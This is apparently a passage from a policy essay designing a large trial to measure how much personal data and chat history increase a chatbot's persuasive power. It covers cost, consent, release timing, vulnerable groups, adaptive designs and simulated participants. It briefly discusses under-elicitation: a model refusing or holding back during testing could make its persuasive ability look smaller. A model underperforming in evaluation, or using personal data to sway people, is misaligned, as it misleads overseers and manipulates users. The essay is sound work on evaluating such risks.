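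Political issues also can't represent every use of a chatbot. The gain from personalization was large in the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where a person's income and age were relevant to the decision. Financial and health choices therefore need their own sample of topics and their own upper bound on the gain. Averaging them with politics could hide a serious gain in the choices that matter most to the individual.

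### Objections to such a trial

This trial would be expensive. With 707 issues, the generic and rich-data groups would need 10,900 people each. Adding 4,000 people each for thin data, medium data and wrong targeting, plus 1,000 controls, brings the total to about 35,000. The control group can be small because total persuasion is a much larger effect than the added effect of personalization, and this design would still measure it to within about a point. If several weeks of chatbot use and the final conversation cost $30 per person, the total would be about $1 million before development work. An academic team would struggle to pay that, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it. The British project recruited more than twice as many people, though for a less demanding task.

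An ethics committee would ask why researchers should use people's private conversations to change their minds. The Reddit experiment shows what happens when researchers skip that question. Participants in this trial would agree beforehand that a chatbot might try to persuade them and might use their data. They could delete parts of their history. The team would forbid the chatbot to make false claims, and would tell participants afterwards what it had done. The chatbot would argue for each side equally often, to limit any overall push on public opinion. Asking for consent makes the setting less realistic, and people who guard their privacy may refuse to take part. But it affects every group equally, so the comparison stays fair for the people who take part. A covert trial would address a slightly better question, but I don't think researchers have any right to experiment on people without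 their consent.

At the British project's average pace, 35,000 conversations would take almost three months, and a developer could release a new version before the results arrive. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would not be enough here. The full trial therefore can't be a condition for every release. A developer could run it once for each major generation, freeze the tested version, and preregister the same procedure for the next one. Between trials, a safety margin has to allow for improvements, and the Code requires signatories to include one. Google DeepMind similarly uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. For personalization, an upper bound above 0.7 points might trigger an early repeat of the trial, even though the limit was 1.

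Under-elicitation, or failing to bring out a model's full ability, is harder to deal with. The Code requires signatories to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse for safety reasons, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Refusals could distort the measured personalization gain in particular, because a request for persuasion looks more suspicious when the prompt includes someone's private history. If the personalized model refused or held back more often, the trial would underestimate the gain.

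Equal effort on the generic and personalized versions does not guarantee that both come equally close to their best. A good generic prompt may take a day to find, while a good way to use a year's memories of a user might take months. Researchers can check for this by measuring the gain from personalization at several levels of effort, for instance after 10, 100 and 1,000 candidate prompts per version. If the gain stays flat, further work probably won't change the result much. If it keeps growing, passing the test today is weak evidence about what a determined campaign could do next year. Outside teams with the same budget could also compete to beat the developer's versions. Neither check can rule out a better method, so any upper bound applies only to the methods tested.

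The number of people a campaign can reach is mainly a reason for a strict limit on total persuasion. Suppose each point on an attitude scale translated into 1% of people changing their vote, which is probably generous. In conversations with 10 million people, an average gain of 0.43 points from personalization would then change 43,000 more votes, but generic conversations would already have changed 850,000. The campaign could get the same extra votes by having generic conversations with 5% more people. Large audiences would justify a stricter limit on the gain from personalization if the campaign had already reached everyone it could.

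The average can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people, which is a stronger reason to distrust it. Suppose personal data added 10 points for 5% of people, such as those in serious debt, and nothing for anyone else. The average gain would be 0.5 points, and the model would probably pass. The spread of answers would rise only from 16 points to about 16.1, too small a change to reveal the problem.

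Detecting a large gain in a known group takes relatively few people. A 10-point gain takes about 40 per version, while showing that a true gain of 0.43 points is below 3 takes about 480. A trial could therefore recruit extra people from a few groups named in advance and set a separate limit for each group. The Code refers to exploitation based on protected characteristics, so researchers could start with groups defined by those characteristics. People who are in debt, bereaved or lonely are other candidates. Researchers would need to choose harmless topics for these participants and offer them support afterwards. The main weakness of this design is that it could miss a vulnerable group that nobody thought to name, and no affordable trial can rule that out.

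### Cheaper options

An adaptive trial changes as it runs, following rules fixed in advance. During development, it can send more pilot participants to the prompts that are doing well. During the decisive test, it can stop early if the gain is clearly below or above the limit. If the true gain is zero, stopping early could avoid recruiting a large share of the 9,700 people per group. The rules must account for repeated checking, because a team that looked at the data five times and used the ordinary 5% threshold each time would get a false positive about 14% of the time. Favouring successful prompts also makes a lucky prompt look better than it is, which is another reason to keep the confirmation sample separate.

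Several developers could instead share a panel of people who had already supplied their profiles and chat histories. One expensive round of data collection, lasting weeks, would then serve many trials, and all the models would be tested on the same population. Each trial would also need fewer recruits if each person discussed several issues, some with a personalized chatbot and others with a generic one. Sharing the control group would save little, because it has only 1,000 people and each model still needs its own generic group. The main danger is that panel members learn to spot persuasion. Limiting how often each person takes part and replacing some of the panel every year would help. An independent body should run the panel, because a developer with free access to it could tune its generic prompts and data restrictions on the same people who would later be used to test them.

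Simulated participants are by far the cheapest option. In an afternoon, a language model can play 10,000 people with different profiles and report how each one's opinion changed. But such a test is least trustworthy for measuring personalization. Real people have histories and moods that no profile contains, while a simulated person consists of little more than the profile, so a message written to fit the profile has an unrealistically easy target. If both models have learned the same stereotypes about older religious men, for example, the persuader's messages will seem perfectly suited to them. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias, just as adding participants can't fix a trial that covers only four issues.

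The team can still use simulations to discard weak prompts before the pilot, provided it applies them equally to both versions and checks that they rank prompts roughly as people do. Simulations could also make the trial smaller. Before each person's conversation, the team could have a model predict their later answer from their profile and the issue, without telling it which group they were in, and adjust for the prediction in the analysis. If the predictions explained another 10% of the remaining variance, the trial would need about 10% fewer people. Even if the predictions were too poor to reduce that number, random assignment would keep the estimate of the gain valid.
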